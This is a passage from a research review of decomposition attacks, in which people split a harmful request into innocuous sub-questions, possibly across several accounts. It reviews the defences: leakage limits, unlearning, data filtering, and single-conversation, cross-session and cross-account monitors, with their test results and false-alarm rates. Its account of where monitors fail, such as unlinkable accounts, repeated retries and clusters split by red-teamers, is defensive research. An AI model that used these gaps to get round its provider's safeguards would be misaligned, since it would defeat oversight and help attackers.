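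In the second case, which OpenAI reported in February 2025, people used its models at every stage of recruitment to apply for remote jobs under false identities. According to Brown and colleagues, the individual requests included drafting cover letters and answering interview questions. Many honest applicants ask for the same things, so each request would be very hard to refuse. OpenAI had to look for patterns across many users.

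The information in a cover letter is hardly restricted, and a weaker model could write a passable one. So although the case fits the pattern of a decomposition attack, it may not meet Sun's condition that the attacker needs the protected model. The model probably helped mainly by letting the applicants produce fluent, convincing material quickly and in large amounts. The harmful part was the false identity, which the model did not have to supply.

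The third case is the explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, which left one person dead and seven injured. Brown and colleagues cite a Reuters report that called it the first incident on US soil in which someone used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. They also cite news reports that the man asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks, but not directly how to build a bomb.

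This is weak evidence of uplift. Ammunition makers publish performance figures, and state laws are public, so a search engine could have answered at least some of his questions. It is also unclear whether he split up a larger question to avoid a refusal, since anyone planning something complicated is likely to ask about its parts one at a time. The case does show that someone with a violent aim may ask questions that look fairly ordinary, which matters for detection even if the answers helped him little.

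Misuse spread over several contexts also features prominently in disclosures from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which Brown, Bhargav and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper. But published cases can't show how common decomposition attacks are, because they include only misuse that somebody detected and chose to report, and a successful attack gives the provider little to detect. Liao and colleagues say that estimating the frequency of attacks would require private usage logs, which they did not have.

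### Physical tasks, newer models and web search

None of these experiments involved a physical task. The agent experiments come closest to testing a complete result, but their tasks exist entirely in software.

The biology figures also describe models from 2025 or earlier. DecompBench includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but none of the experiments includes GPT-6 Astra, whose extra filters might block more of the sub-questions. It is hard to predict whether newer models would make the figures higher or lower, because a newer protected model has more knowledge to leak, but a newer free model can do more without it. Qwen2.5-7B was a reasonable choice of weak attacker when Brown and colleagues began, but anyone can now download a much better model.

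The most useful comparison still missing is with a thorough web search. Brown and colleagues argue that a search engine or an unrestricted free model is enough for most of the tasks in older safety tests, but their own procedure had no step to remove questions that a search could answer.

A better experiment would test the same assembling model with no help, with a search engine, and with the protected model's answers. Suppose it scored 25% with no help, 40% with the search engine and 48% with the protected model. The uplift as usually measured would be 23 percentage points, but only 8 of those would be more than the attacker could have gained from a search. If the search engine had left the score at 25%, all 23 points would be beyond what a search provided.

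## Limiting what answers can reveal

A provider that doesn't know who is asking can still try to limit leakage, which is how much anyone can learn from its answers about a restricted question. Glukhov and colleagues took the idea of such a limit from differential privacy. A provider that enforced one would not have to recognise attackers or decide which sub-questions are harmless.

### Expected leakage

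The leakage formula scores replies that the attacker has already received. But a provider has to choose its safeguards before the model replies, and a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Glukhov's definition of a safe system therefore uses expected leakage, which is the average over all the replies the model might give, with likelier replies counting for more. For a restricted question q and a set of k questions that the attacker asks, it is:

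L = Σ P(h) × Σ p(a | h, q) × ln [ p(a | h, q) / p(a | q) ].

The first sum runs over every possible record h of the k questions and their replies, and P(h) is the probability of that record. The second sum runs over the restricted answers a and gives the leakage from that record.

An information censorship mechanism is a program between the model and the user that can change or withhold replies, and that keeps expected leakage within a limit. Write ε for the limit in nats and Φ for the set of beliefs that attackers might start with. The mechanism has to ensure that:

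L ≤ ε for every starting belief in Φ and every choice of k questions.

This limit holds whatever the attacker believes and asks, but only on average over the model's replies. An attacker who gets an unusually revealing set of replies can still learn more than ε.

### Adding up several answers

No provider could check every set of questions. Even with only 1,000 possible questions, there are more than a thousand trillion ways to choose six. The mechanism also can't rely on what the attacker asked earlier, because each question may come in a new conversation. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a composition theorem, which turns a limit on single answers into a limit on several:

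leakage from k answers ≤ k × ε + D.

Here ε is the limit for one answer. D measures how much the replies depend on one another once the restricted answer is fixed. D is zero if the restricted answer determines every reply, or if the replies are otherwise independent.

In the four-town example, the limit has to account for what employees already know. Either reply by itself leaks 0.35 nats to an employee who knows nothing yet, but that figure is too low for a limit. Someone who already knows that the site is on the coast gains 0.69 nats from the reply about trains. Once Φ includes that belief, the limit is 0.69 nats for one answer and 1.39 for two, which is exactly what the two replies leak together. D is zero because the town determines both replies.

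D is not always zero. Suppose the firm gives each town a codename at random. One reply reveals that the new site is called Heron, and another lists which codename belongs to which town. Either reply alone leaks nothing about the location to an employee who hasn't seen the other, but together they leak the full 1.39 nats. Adding up the single-answer figures without D would give a total of zero.

### Answering at random

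The simplest mechanism that meets such a limit is randomised response. The program passes on the model's reply with probability t and otherwise returns an empty one. Because the choice doesn't depend on what the reply contains, an empty reply tells the attacker nothing. The expected leakage from one question is then t times what it would be without the mechanism, so the provider can set:

t = ε / (the largest expected leakage from any single answer).

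If the result is more than 1, the provider can answer every time. Suppose the firm wants a limit of 0.1 nats per answer. The largest leakage is 0.69 nats, so t is about 0.14 and the assistant answers roughly one question in seven. This assumes that the assistant still refuses to name the town. Otherwise the most revealing question would be the forbidden one, which leaks 1.39 nats, and t would have to be half as large.

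An employee who asks both questions once now learns 0.11 nats on average, within the theorem's limit of 0.2. But about 2% of the time both replies get through, and then she knows the town. If 1,000 employees tried, about 20 would find out. A limit on the average may be enough for an office move, but it is less reassuring when one successful attacker could do great harm.

Innocent users lose just as many answers. If a reply is worth u to the person who books the firm's travel, and an empty reply is worth nothing, the average value is:

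t × u + (1 − t) × 0 = t × u.

The travel booker therefore loses 86% of the assistant's value on these questions, and would lose even more if the limit applied to a whole attack. To keep six answers within 0.1 nats in total, the firm could allow only 0.017 nats each and would answer about one question in 42.

A cleverer mechanism might waste fewer answers, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound that applies to all of them. The amount that a reply can teach an innocent user is at most the sum of:

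- the leakage limit ε
- the uncertainty that would remain about the user's question if the restricted answer were known
- the amount that the reply teaches an attacker about answers that aren't restricted

For the travel booker, the second amount is zero, because anyone who knows the town can look up its trains. It is large for someone who asks about the new canteen's opening hours, because knowing the town doesn't reveal them. The third amount is slightly above zero for the question about trains, because a rail link also makes Oakford, the wrong town, more likely. But a provider can hardly count on accurate answers to mislead attackers.

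So the people who lose information are mainly those whose questions would also be answered by the restricted information. In chemistry or computer security, many of them will be doing legitimate work on the same subject. The bound also applies to each restricted question separately, so adding another restricted question can only reduce what innocent users may learn.

### What the provider would have to know

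The firm has one secret, with four possible answers, but the provider of a general model would first have to list every question it wants to restrict, because limiting what people learn about an office's location doesn't limit what they learn about its opening date.

The provider would also need to know what attackers already believe. If Φ includes someone who gives the right answer a 1% chance and could become certain of it from one reply, the largest leakage is 4.6 nats and t falls to about 2%. The leakage grows without limit as that starting probability approaches zero, so a provider that made no assumptions about its attackers could answer almost no questions. Even known attackers can start with different beliefs about the same questions. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Glukhov and colleagues found their three assembling models hard to compare, partly for this reason.

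Finally, the provider would have to find the most revealing question that anyone could ask. This is easy for a table with two columns, but a language model accepts any text, so the provider could miss a question whose answer reveals more than the limit allows. The theorems are therefore more useful for understanding what a guarantee would require than for building one.

Repeated questions cause a further problem. If the program makes a new random choice each time, someone who asks about trains R times gets at least one reply with probability 1 − (1 − t)^R. Sun and colleagues use the same formula for attackers who retry blocked requests. With t at 0.14, it gives:

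| Times asked | Chance of at least one reply | Limit from the theorem (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.1 |
| 7 | 66% | 0.7 |
| 15 | 90% | 1.5 |
| 30 | 99% | 3.0 |

The theorem still holds, because every attempt counts as another question. But after 14 attempts the total limit is higher than 1.39 nats, which is all there is to learn about the town. A limit per answer is therefore useful only if the provider can also limit the number of answers, and to do that it has to know which requests come from the same person.

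The firm could instead make one random choice for each question and keep to it. Repeating the question would then achieve nothing, but the travel booker would either always get an answer about trains or never get one. The program would also have to recognise a question when it is reworded.

### Less detailed answers

Safe-completion, OpenAI's training method for GPT-5, also limits what an answer reveals, but it relies on judging each response instead of calculating a bound. When a subject is close to the limit, the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe allows general information but not detailed instructions or troubleshooting for wrongdoing.

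Nothing in this training would make an assistant vague about the rail link, because that subject looks harmless. Attackers would still get detailed answers on such subjects, as would innocent users. Subjects that look sensitive would get less detailed answers for everyone, including professionals who need an exact figure.

A general answer can also reveal more than it seems to. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. When models answered the ambiguous version in general terms, their answers were often unsafe even when they contained no instructions, because they could still point to a useful mechanism or weakness. Models did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it.

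Suppose someone asks the firm's assistant how staff will get to the new site. The answer "Mostly by train, with a short walk along the seafront" contains no place names or timetables, but it reveals both facts the employee needs. If the assistant instead explains how to claim travel costs, it reveals neither.

Uppaal and colleagues also found that models were less consistently safe on requests for explanations or troubleshooting than on requests for plans and procedures. This matters for decomposition attacks because an attacker can easily phrase a sub-question as a request for an explanation. Small changes in wording also affected whether models responded safely to ambiguous prompts, so two innocent people with the same need may get different amounts of help.

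When the method works, innocent users can still get answers that are nearly as useful. When a model responded safely to both the benign and the ambiguous version of a task, its response to the ambiguous version scored only 0.04 lower for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1. A single grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave these scores, and it was also one of the models tested.

### Removing knowledge from the model

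People can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't contain, no matter how often they ask or how many accounts they use. Developers can try to remove knowledge after training or keep the model from learning it.

Unlearning is extra training that suppresses what a model already knows. Glukhov and colleagues applied an unlearning method called RMU to Llama-3.1-70B, using texts on biology and computer security. The table shows the model's scores before and after unlearning on the WMDP questions and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%.

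| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 81.9% | 44.2% |
| WMDP, computer security | 56.2% | 29.9% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| MMLU | 82.4% | 76.0% |

After unlearning, the model was much worse at answering the restricted questions directly, but the decomposition attack worked about as well as before. This is probably because the sub-questions were about more general facts, which the unlearning had not removed.

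The chemistry score fell by ten points, although the researchers had not targeted chemistry, and the general knowledge score fell by more than six. Innocent users would have lost some of the answers they needed, and the method would have provided little protection. The researchers lacked the resources to tune the method for this model, so a better-tuned version might remove more of the dangerous knowledge or do less damage.

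Filtering the training data seems to remove knowledge more thoroughly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. In the stricter version, they discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, they used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents for the last phase of training.

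When questions came without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues did not try a decomposition attack. Their models should be little help with sub-questions about the subjects they never learned, but they can still answer any sub-question that needs only ordinary biology.

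The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but those tests could have missed the most likely losses. To check that the models still knew harmless biology, the researchers used school and college questions but left out virology and medical genomics, because those subjects overlap with the material they were trying to remove. Doctors and vaccine researchers are among the people most likely to need those subjects. The list of terms was also imprecise. In the last phase of training it caught 9.4% of documents, nearly half of which the classifier would have kept.

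These models are also far less capable than commercial ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford which found that filtering reduced knowledge of the removed subject more in larger models. That is encouraging, but the largest model in the study had only 1.8 billion parameters. Some developers of biological models already filter their data. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, for example, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus.

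Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using information it is given later. In a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up some of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues note that such a model would give a person limited extra help, because the person could use the same search tool directly.

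### Fuller answers for verified users

A model's ability to use supplied knowledge could also help a provider serve people with a good reason to ask. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the provider could train a filtered model, keep the dual-use material in a separate database, and connect the two only for trusted users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes another training technique that can produce two models, one with the dual-use ability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

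Verifying who is asking can greatly reduce the number of legitimate users that a strict limit blocks. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask the firm's assistant about the rail link, and 900 of them work in departments that the firm has approved. With randomised response for everyone, about 856 people would get an empty reply. If approved staff always got an answer, that number would fall to about 86. People with an innocent reason to ask but no approval would still lose out, such as the student who is writing a guide for new staff. Outside a single firm, they might include independent researchers, employees of small companies, and anyone who would rather not prove who they are.

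This approach gives up the main advantage of a leakage limit, that the provider doesn't need to know who is asking. Sun and colleagues list restricting access to particular purposes as one measure that could help against decomposition attacks, but warn that it makes access harder for users and that attackers may find ways around it. Approved users can also pass answers on, so the employee who wants to know about the trains could ask a friend in the travel office.

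## Detecting a harmful aim across several requests

The firm could also look at the employee's two questions together. A stateful monitor is a safeguard that evaluates a request together with earlier ones. The simplest kind checks a single conversation, while others track one user across many conversations or compare conversations from different accounts. A monitor that covers more conversations can connect more parts of an attack, but it also processes more innocent conversations and needs more private information.

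### Within one conversation

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that reassesses the whole conversation each time the user adds a request. It considers the first request alone, then the first two together, and so on. If the employee asked both her questions in one conversation, this monitor would consider them together as soon as the second arrived.

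The researchers built DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks that includes work for agents, requests for images and ordinary questions. Each task has a version split into parts that look harmless. A small model with a carefully written prompt achieved a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It remained effective when the researchers mixed in many random tasks. They describe defence against this kind of attack as "surprisingly easy".

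Some of the same researchers had found harmful aims harder to detect in an earlier study, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*. They gave frontier models 50 agent tasks and asked whether the user's aim was malicious. The best accuracy was 86%, and the models did much worse on the split tasks than on the original harmful instructions. Adding unrelated harmless subtasks reduced accuracy sharply. Neither basic prompt changes nor combining several models reliably helped, and more capable models were not naturally better monitors.

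The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the gap between 86% and 93% means little by itself. They disagree more seriously about whether a better prompt and a small model are enough. The later team put more work into its prompt, which may explain the improvement, but a prompt that works well on one set of tasks may do worse on another.

Pramod and colleagues provide a partial check by testing other monitors on 1,165 of the agent tasks in DecomposedHarm. They turned the tasks, half of them harmful, into full transcripts of an agent at work. Each monitor could wrongly flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. The table shows the results with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitoring model. A flag is well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the user's aim.

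| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far, for its overall intent | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation so far, for the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations selected from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Reading the earlier messages raised the share of harmful transcripts flagged by 15 to 18 percentage points. But the monitor that read only the current message already flagged 78%, so many of these transcripts must contain a step that looks harmful by itself. An attack that met Sun's conditions would probably be harder to detect.

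Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. This is a problem because, before the first harmful step, the conversation may be just like an innocent one. Of the 21 early flags the researchers inspected, most were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came before the conversation contained anything harmful. DecomposedHarm's scoring counts any flag up to the labelled subtask as a success, so it doesn't penalise a monitor for stopping people too soon.

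Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. The flags could still help a provider decide whether to review an account, since the user had asked for something harmful.

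The timing results are less certain than the flag rates. One Gemma model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated its tools, and other models decided where the harm began. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message as the starting point in 67.5% of them. Pramod and colleagues also chose the alarm thresholds on the same transcripts they used for the results. The share of well-timed flags was about 12 percentage points lower on average when the thresholds were chosen on separate transcripts.

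### Across one user's conversations

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time cannot connect requests that a user makes in separate conversations. The employee opened a new conversation, so the firm would have to keep a record for each account.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested such a record in their 2025 study of misuse uplift. They counted sub-questions from their own 50 biology questions as harmful and those from WMDP as harmless. They measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

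Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.60 on single sub-questions. Training it on a fifth of the sub-questions raised its score to 0.76, still below the 0.89 it scored on jailbreaks after similar training.

The researchers then gave each simulated user a history of 10 to 400 requests. The trained Llama Guard scored every request, and the monitor kept the 30 most suspicious. When a new request arrived, a model read this list and decided whether the user was harmful. If the model judged the user harmful, the system would refuse the user's later requests. A list of the 30 most recent requests would be simpler, but it would drop the first of two related questions if the user asked them months apart.

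The list helped a larger model much more than a smaller one. Llama-3-70B's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, while that of the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms still rose considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history. The method also depends on the first score. An ordinary question about trains would probably score low, so it might never get onto the list.

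Giving a model the complete history would avoid that problem, but the model might then miss the connection. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested this with Claude models on two sets of scenarios, an easier one and one in which the attacks were visible only across sessions. A model that read every message in order caught about half as many attacks in the second set, even though the histories fitted comfortably into its context. A model that read only the 50 highest-ranked fragments showed no such drop. This agrees with what Fu and colleagues found when they scattered fragments through old books. However, each of Azarafrooz's sets had only 54 scenarios, and he used first-draft prompts, so the size of the difference could easily change.

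*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious the requests sound. Experts first break each kind of attack into the capabilities it requires. After every session, a model reads the assistant's replies and marks which of those capabilities they supplied. Magnet adds the marks to the user's record and flags the user once the record covers a large enough share of the capabilities required for any one attack.

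The firm's list for its new office would have two entries, one for the coast and one for the rail link. The employee's first conversation gives the record (1, 0) and her second gives (0, 1). Together they make (1, 1), so she now has both pieces, although each reply looked harmless. Asking about the coast again doesn't change the record. Harmless conversations don't change it either, so they can't remove the useful evidence.

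Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, some from real ChatGPT conversations and others from simulated attacks. They report a combined precision and recall score of 84.0% for Magnet, and its precision works out at about 95.5%.

| Detector | Attacks caught (recall) | Flags that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
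| Reads the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% |

Keeping any record across sessions made a large difference. Magnet's lead of three percentage points over the other stateful detector is much less certain, because it would amount to only about five attacks if half of the scenarios were attacks. But when a history contained the same session 25 times, Magnet caught 66% of the attacks, compared with 43% for the detector that read 20 messages.

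The attacks covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and an improvised incendiary device. Magnet can find only attacks that an expert has already broken into a list of parts, so it would miss unfamiliar ones. An innocent user's requests might also match a list by accident. A web developer, for example, could build a login page in one session and write code that sends email in another. Isak and Dressman recommend combining the record with separate evidence about intent, which might help in such cases but brings back the difficulty of judging intent.

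### Across accounts

If the employee asks about the coast from her own account and a friend asks about trains from his, neither account's history contains both questions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built their 2026 monitor for attacks of this kind. It doesn't try to find out who owns the accounts. Instead, it looks for similar requests and examines them together, in four steps:

1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor reads the current request and its conversation and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
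2. **Embed.** Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get similar numbers.
3. **Cluster.** The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar conversations. If one is close enough, the conversation joins it and the centre moves slightly. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.
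4. **Escalate.** If the request or its cluster is suspicious enough, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related conversations, then decides whether to allow it.

Suppose the firm refuses any request that scores 0.8 or more, and reviews a cluster when its three highest scores add up to at least 1. Three accounts ask about the new site, and their requests score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. Each score is well below 0.8, but they add up to 1.05, so the reviewing model reads all three requests. It may then detect that the answers would identify the town. The real system works similarly, but it also requires a minimum number of suspicious conversations, and the researchers set its thresholds on separate data. They instruct the reviewing model to treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one.

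Clustering makes this fast enough to do while users wait. A provider with a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters could compare a new request with the 5,000 cluster centres instead of with every conversation. Most requests then need no further review. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that the extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

They tested the monitor on the attacks described earlier, in which a weak model directed several GPT-5.2 agents through cybersecurity exercises. They hid the agents' conversations among harmless ones from programming and web-browsing collections. Both the new monitor and a standard one that read each conversation separately used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of the attack's harmful requests.

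| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With a looser threshold and 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of attacks and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse 9.01% of harmless conversations to catch as many attacks.

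The stateful monitor also cut the time to detection by about 30% on the researchers' main measure, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Part of this improvement comes from catching more attacks, because a missed attack counts as if the monitor had detected it at the end. Earlier detection is still valuable in a cyberattack, where the first steps may only gather information before the last ones do the damage.

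Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this directly, because its results for the two amounts of traffic use different refusal rates. The advantage probably narrows because more harmless conversations resemble parts of an attack and end up in the same clusters. If a thousand people ask the firm's assistant about travel to the new site, the employee's question may be among the least suspicious in its cluster.

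Six testers then spent two months looking for weaknesses, with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters. They found that it sometimes split one attack across neighbouring clusters and kept ambiguous conversations in memory too long, which caused false alarms. The final version therefore checks several related clusters and keeps only the most suspicious distinct conversations in each. The testers also found that the monitor caught repeated jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse versions of the same prompt when they change accounts. This is useful to a provider even if decomposition attacks turn out to be uncommon.

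The researchers don't claim to have solved the problem. Their monitor can detect an attack only if its parts leave enough evidence that is similar and at least slightly suspicious. The exercises leave some, since every part concerns the same target system, but the employee's two questions leave much less.

### Requests with the same aim but different subjects

An ordinary embedding is good at finding requests about the same subject, but the parts of a task may have different subjects. The school that wanted a water tank asked one question about dry spells and another about gutters. A system that matches subjects might group the first with questions about holiday weather and the second with questions about house repairs.

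Liao and colleagues instead trained a small embedding model to match requests by aim. Using pairs of sub-questions from the same task, they trained it to give those sub-questions similar embeddings and to give sub-questions from different tasks dissimilar ones. When a new request arrives, their system retrieves the stored requests most likely to share its aim. A second model then uses the new and retrieved requests to infer the task behind them and classify it as harmful or not.

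The researchers tested retrieval on sub-questions that another model had reworded. In its first ten results, their retrieval model found 64.9% of the other parts of the same task, compared with 58.8% for the best alternative, which was more than 25 times as large. Llama-3.1-8B, acting as the judge, identified 49.5% of harmful aims when given one retrieved request and 76.5% when given five. With five, 91.2% of its harmful verdicts were correct. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, produced fewer false positives but identified only 58.5% of the harmful aims.

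Those tests searched only among parts of other split-up tasks. To make the search more realistic, Liao and colleagues added 50,000 requests from real ChatGPT users. The first result still came from the right task about 95% of the time. That rate fell to about 77% when they also added five similar requests from other tasks for each request they tested. For harmful tasks, with further competing tasks added, the first result was correct 62% of the time with the best retrieval model and 51% with the worst.

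The number of unrelated requests is less of a problem than the number of similar ones, which makes attacks on dual-use subjects harder to detect. When the system retrieves the wrong requests, it may also combine questions from unrelated people into a harmful plan that none of them had. Liao and colleagues warn that this could lead a provider to block innocent users, and they present the method as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence.

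### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor can be right about nearly every conversation and still be wrong about nearly every alarm. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 conversations and ten of them are attacks. Its monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations:

- attacks caught: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000.

About 99% of the alarms are therefore false. To make even half of them correct, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate from one harmless conversation in 1,000 to about one in 111,000.

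The monitors in this section have false-positive rates much higher than 0.1%. The next table applies their test results to a million cases that include ten attacks. For Magnet, a case is a user rather than a conversation, and its false-positive rate of about 3.6% assumes that half of its test scenarios were attacks. The figures are rough because real traffic will differ from the tests.

| Monitor | Attacks caught out of 10 | False alarms |
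|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9 | 1,000 |
| Cross-account monitor, 1.47% false positives | 6 or 7 | 14,700 |
| Magnet, about 3.6% false positives | 7 or 8 | 36,000 |
| Conversation monitor that judges actions, 10% false positives | 9 | 100,000 |

Ignoring how rare attacks are when judging a monitor is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test for monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by models, accounts for rarity by estimating precision, the share of flags that are correct, when 8% of cases are harmful. It calls a monitor informative if it catches at least 75% of harmful cases with a precision of at least 70%. A monitor that just met this standard could wrongly flag about 2.8% of harmless cases. If only ten cases in a million were attacks, it would raise about 28,000 false alarms, so meeting the standard at 8% is weak evidence that a monitor would be useful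 where attacks are far rarer.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect for agents that someone else has taken over. Despite an AUC of 0.879, one detector raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. The share of correct alarms was 11.7% when all the harmless cases in the test were ordinary, but 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. A monitor for dual-use questions will have to handle many harmless cases that resemble attacks.

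A second check can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a slower model reviews the 1,009 alarms in the first example, dismisses 99% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the true ones. About ten false alarms and eight true ones remain, which is few enough for people to investigate properly. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues escalate suspicious clusters for a similar reason. But the second check has to make different mistakes from the first. If both models flag anyone who mentions a software flaw, the second won't clear the security researchers whom the first flagged by mistake.

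If a monitor raises ten false alarms and eight true ones, the provider could reasonably have a person read the flagged conversations, but automatic bans would punish more innocent users than attackers. Frequent users are more likely to be flagged by mistake. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per conversation, someone who has 500 harmless conversations in a year would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. A provider that kept a permanent record of alarms would therefore come to suspect many of its most regular users.

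### The cost in privacy

People tell language models about their health, their work and their families, and a stateful monitor may need to keep some of this information for longer than the conversation requires. How much it keeps depends on the design. A monitor for one conversation doesn't need to keep anything after the conversation ends. The list tested by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues holds up to 30 requests for each user, chosen because they look suspicious. Magnet could keep only a row of ones and zeros, although a model has to read every reply to produce it. Even without the text, this row would be sensitive because it records dangerous capabilities. The cross-account monitor and the retrieval system need to store requests from many users.

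Keeping this material for longer helps to detect slow attacks. If the employee waits six months between her two questions, the firm can connect them only if it still has the first. But a longer history also exposes more information to staff, hackers and courts, and includes more old remarks that the monitor could misclassify. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access control and auditing among the questions a provider would have to settle before using their system. Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor as a form of surveillance and treat its false alarms as both an ethical and a technical problem.

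Comparing accounts also means that strangers' questions can affect how the monitor treats an innocent user. The travel booker might have a question refused because it resembles suspicious questions from people she has never met. The firm could hardly explain the refusal without revealing what those people had asked, so she would find it hard to challenge.

Providers already compare conversations in some cases, as in OpenAI's account reviews and Anthropic's investigation of the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic's researchers have also described Clio, a system that groups conversations to study how people use Claude, with measures to protect privacy. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues consider repeatedly grouping all past conversations too slow and expensive for live monitoring, but an investigation doesn't need immediate results. Human reviewers can also judge the evidence before the provider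 closes an account, though by then the attacker may already have the answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer memory features that let their assistants use information from earlier chats. Liao and colleagues point out that these features make it technically realistic to retrieve information across sessions. But a user who lets an assistant remember a food allergy has not necessarily agreed to let the company search old conversations for signs of a crime. A provider that wants to use the same history for both purposes should tell users that it does, how long it keeps the history, and who can read it.

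## What a provider can detect when requests cannot be linked to one person

A monitor that compares accounts works when something connects the parts of an attack, such as a shared target. Sun and colleagues ask what a provider can do when nothing connects the parts. They prove a limit that applies to every monitor. Better reasoning can't overcome it, because the provider never receives the evidence the monitor would need.

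The argument depends on the difference between a linkable group and an access coalition. A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can tie together, usually because they come from the same account. An access coalition is whoever receives the answers and can combine them, whether one person or several working together.

If the employee asks about the coast and a friend asks about trains on her behalf, their requests form two linkable groups but only one access coalition. When a business sends all its customers' requests through one account, a single linkable group contains many separate coalitions. Providers can observe linkable groups, but whether an attack succeeds depends on the coalitions.

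### Three accounts, one person or three

Suppose the firm's list had eight towns instead of four, so the employee also needed to know whether the town has a university. The assistant receives one question about the coast, one about the trains and one about the university, each from a different account.

The three accounts might belong to strangers, one arranging insurance, one booking travel and one recruiting graduates, or they might all belong to the employee. The wording, order, timing and account details could be exactly the same in both cases. If the assistant answers, each stranger learns one fact, but the employee can combine all three and learn which town it is.

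Any rule for allowing or refusing requests has to treat the two cases alike, because the provider has the same information in both. This holds even if the rule is partly random, since the same random draws would lead to the same decisions. Sun and colleagues show that it also holds for rules that use anything the provider computes from the requests, including draft answers, filter scores and the model's internal states. A monitor that understood the three questions better still couldn't work out from them who will read the answers.

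The provider could stop the employee by refusing all three questions, but it would then refuse the three strangers too. Whether this is practical depends on how many innocent people it would have to refuse.

### The price of stopping an attack

Sun and colleagues first answer this for an attacker who asks for each piece once and doesn't try again after a refusal. They assume that the provider knows exactly which piece each request would supply, but can't tell the attacker's request from the matched benign requests for the same piece. The lowest attack success rate it can then achieve is:

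attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the number of innocent requests that the provider is willing to refuse, on average. D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every task. The provider can stop a task by withholding just one of its pieces, so D counts only the innocent requests for the least requested piece of each task, added up over all tasks.

At the firm, 40 innocent people might ask about the coast, 100 about trains and 25 about the university. Refusing the question about the university protects the town's name while turning away the fewest innocent people, so D is 25. If the firm will turn away only five innocent people on average, it can refuse everyone who asks about the university with a probability of one in five. The employee then succeeds 80% of the time, which is 1 − 5/25.

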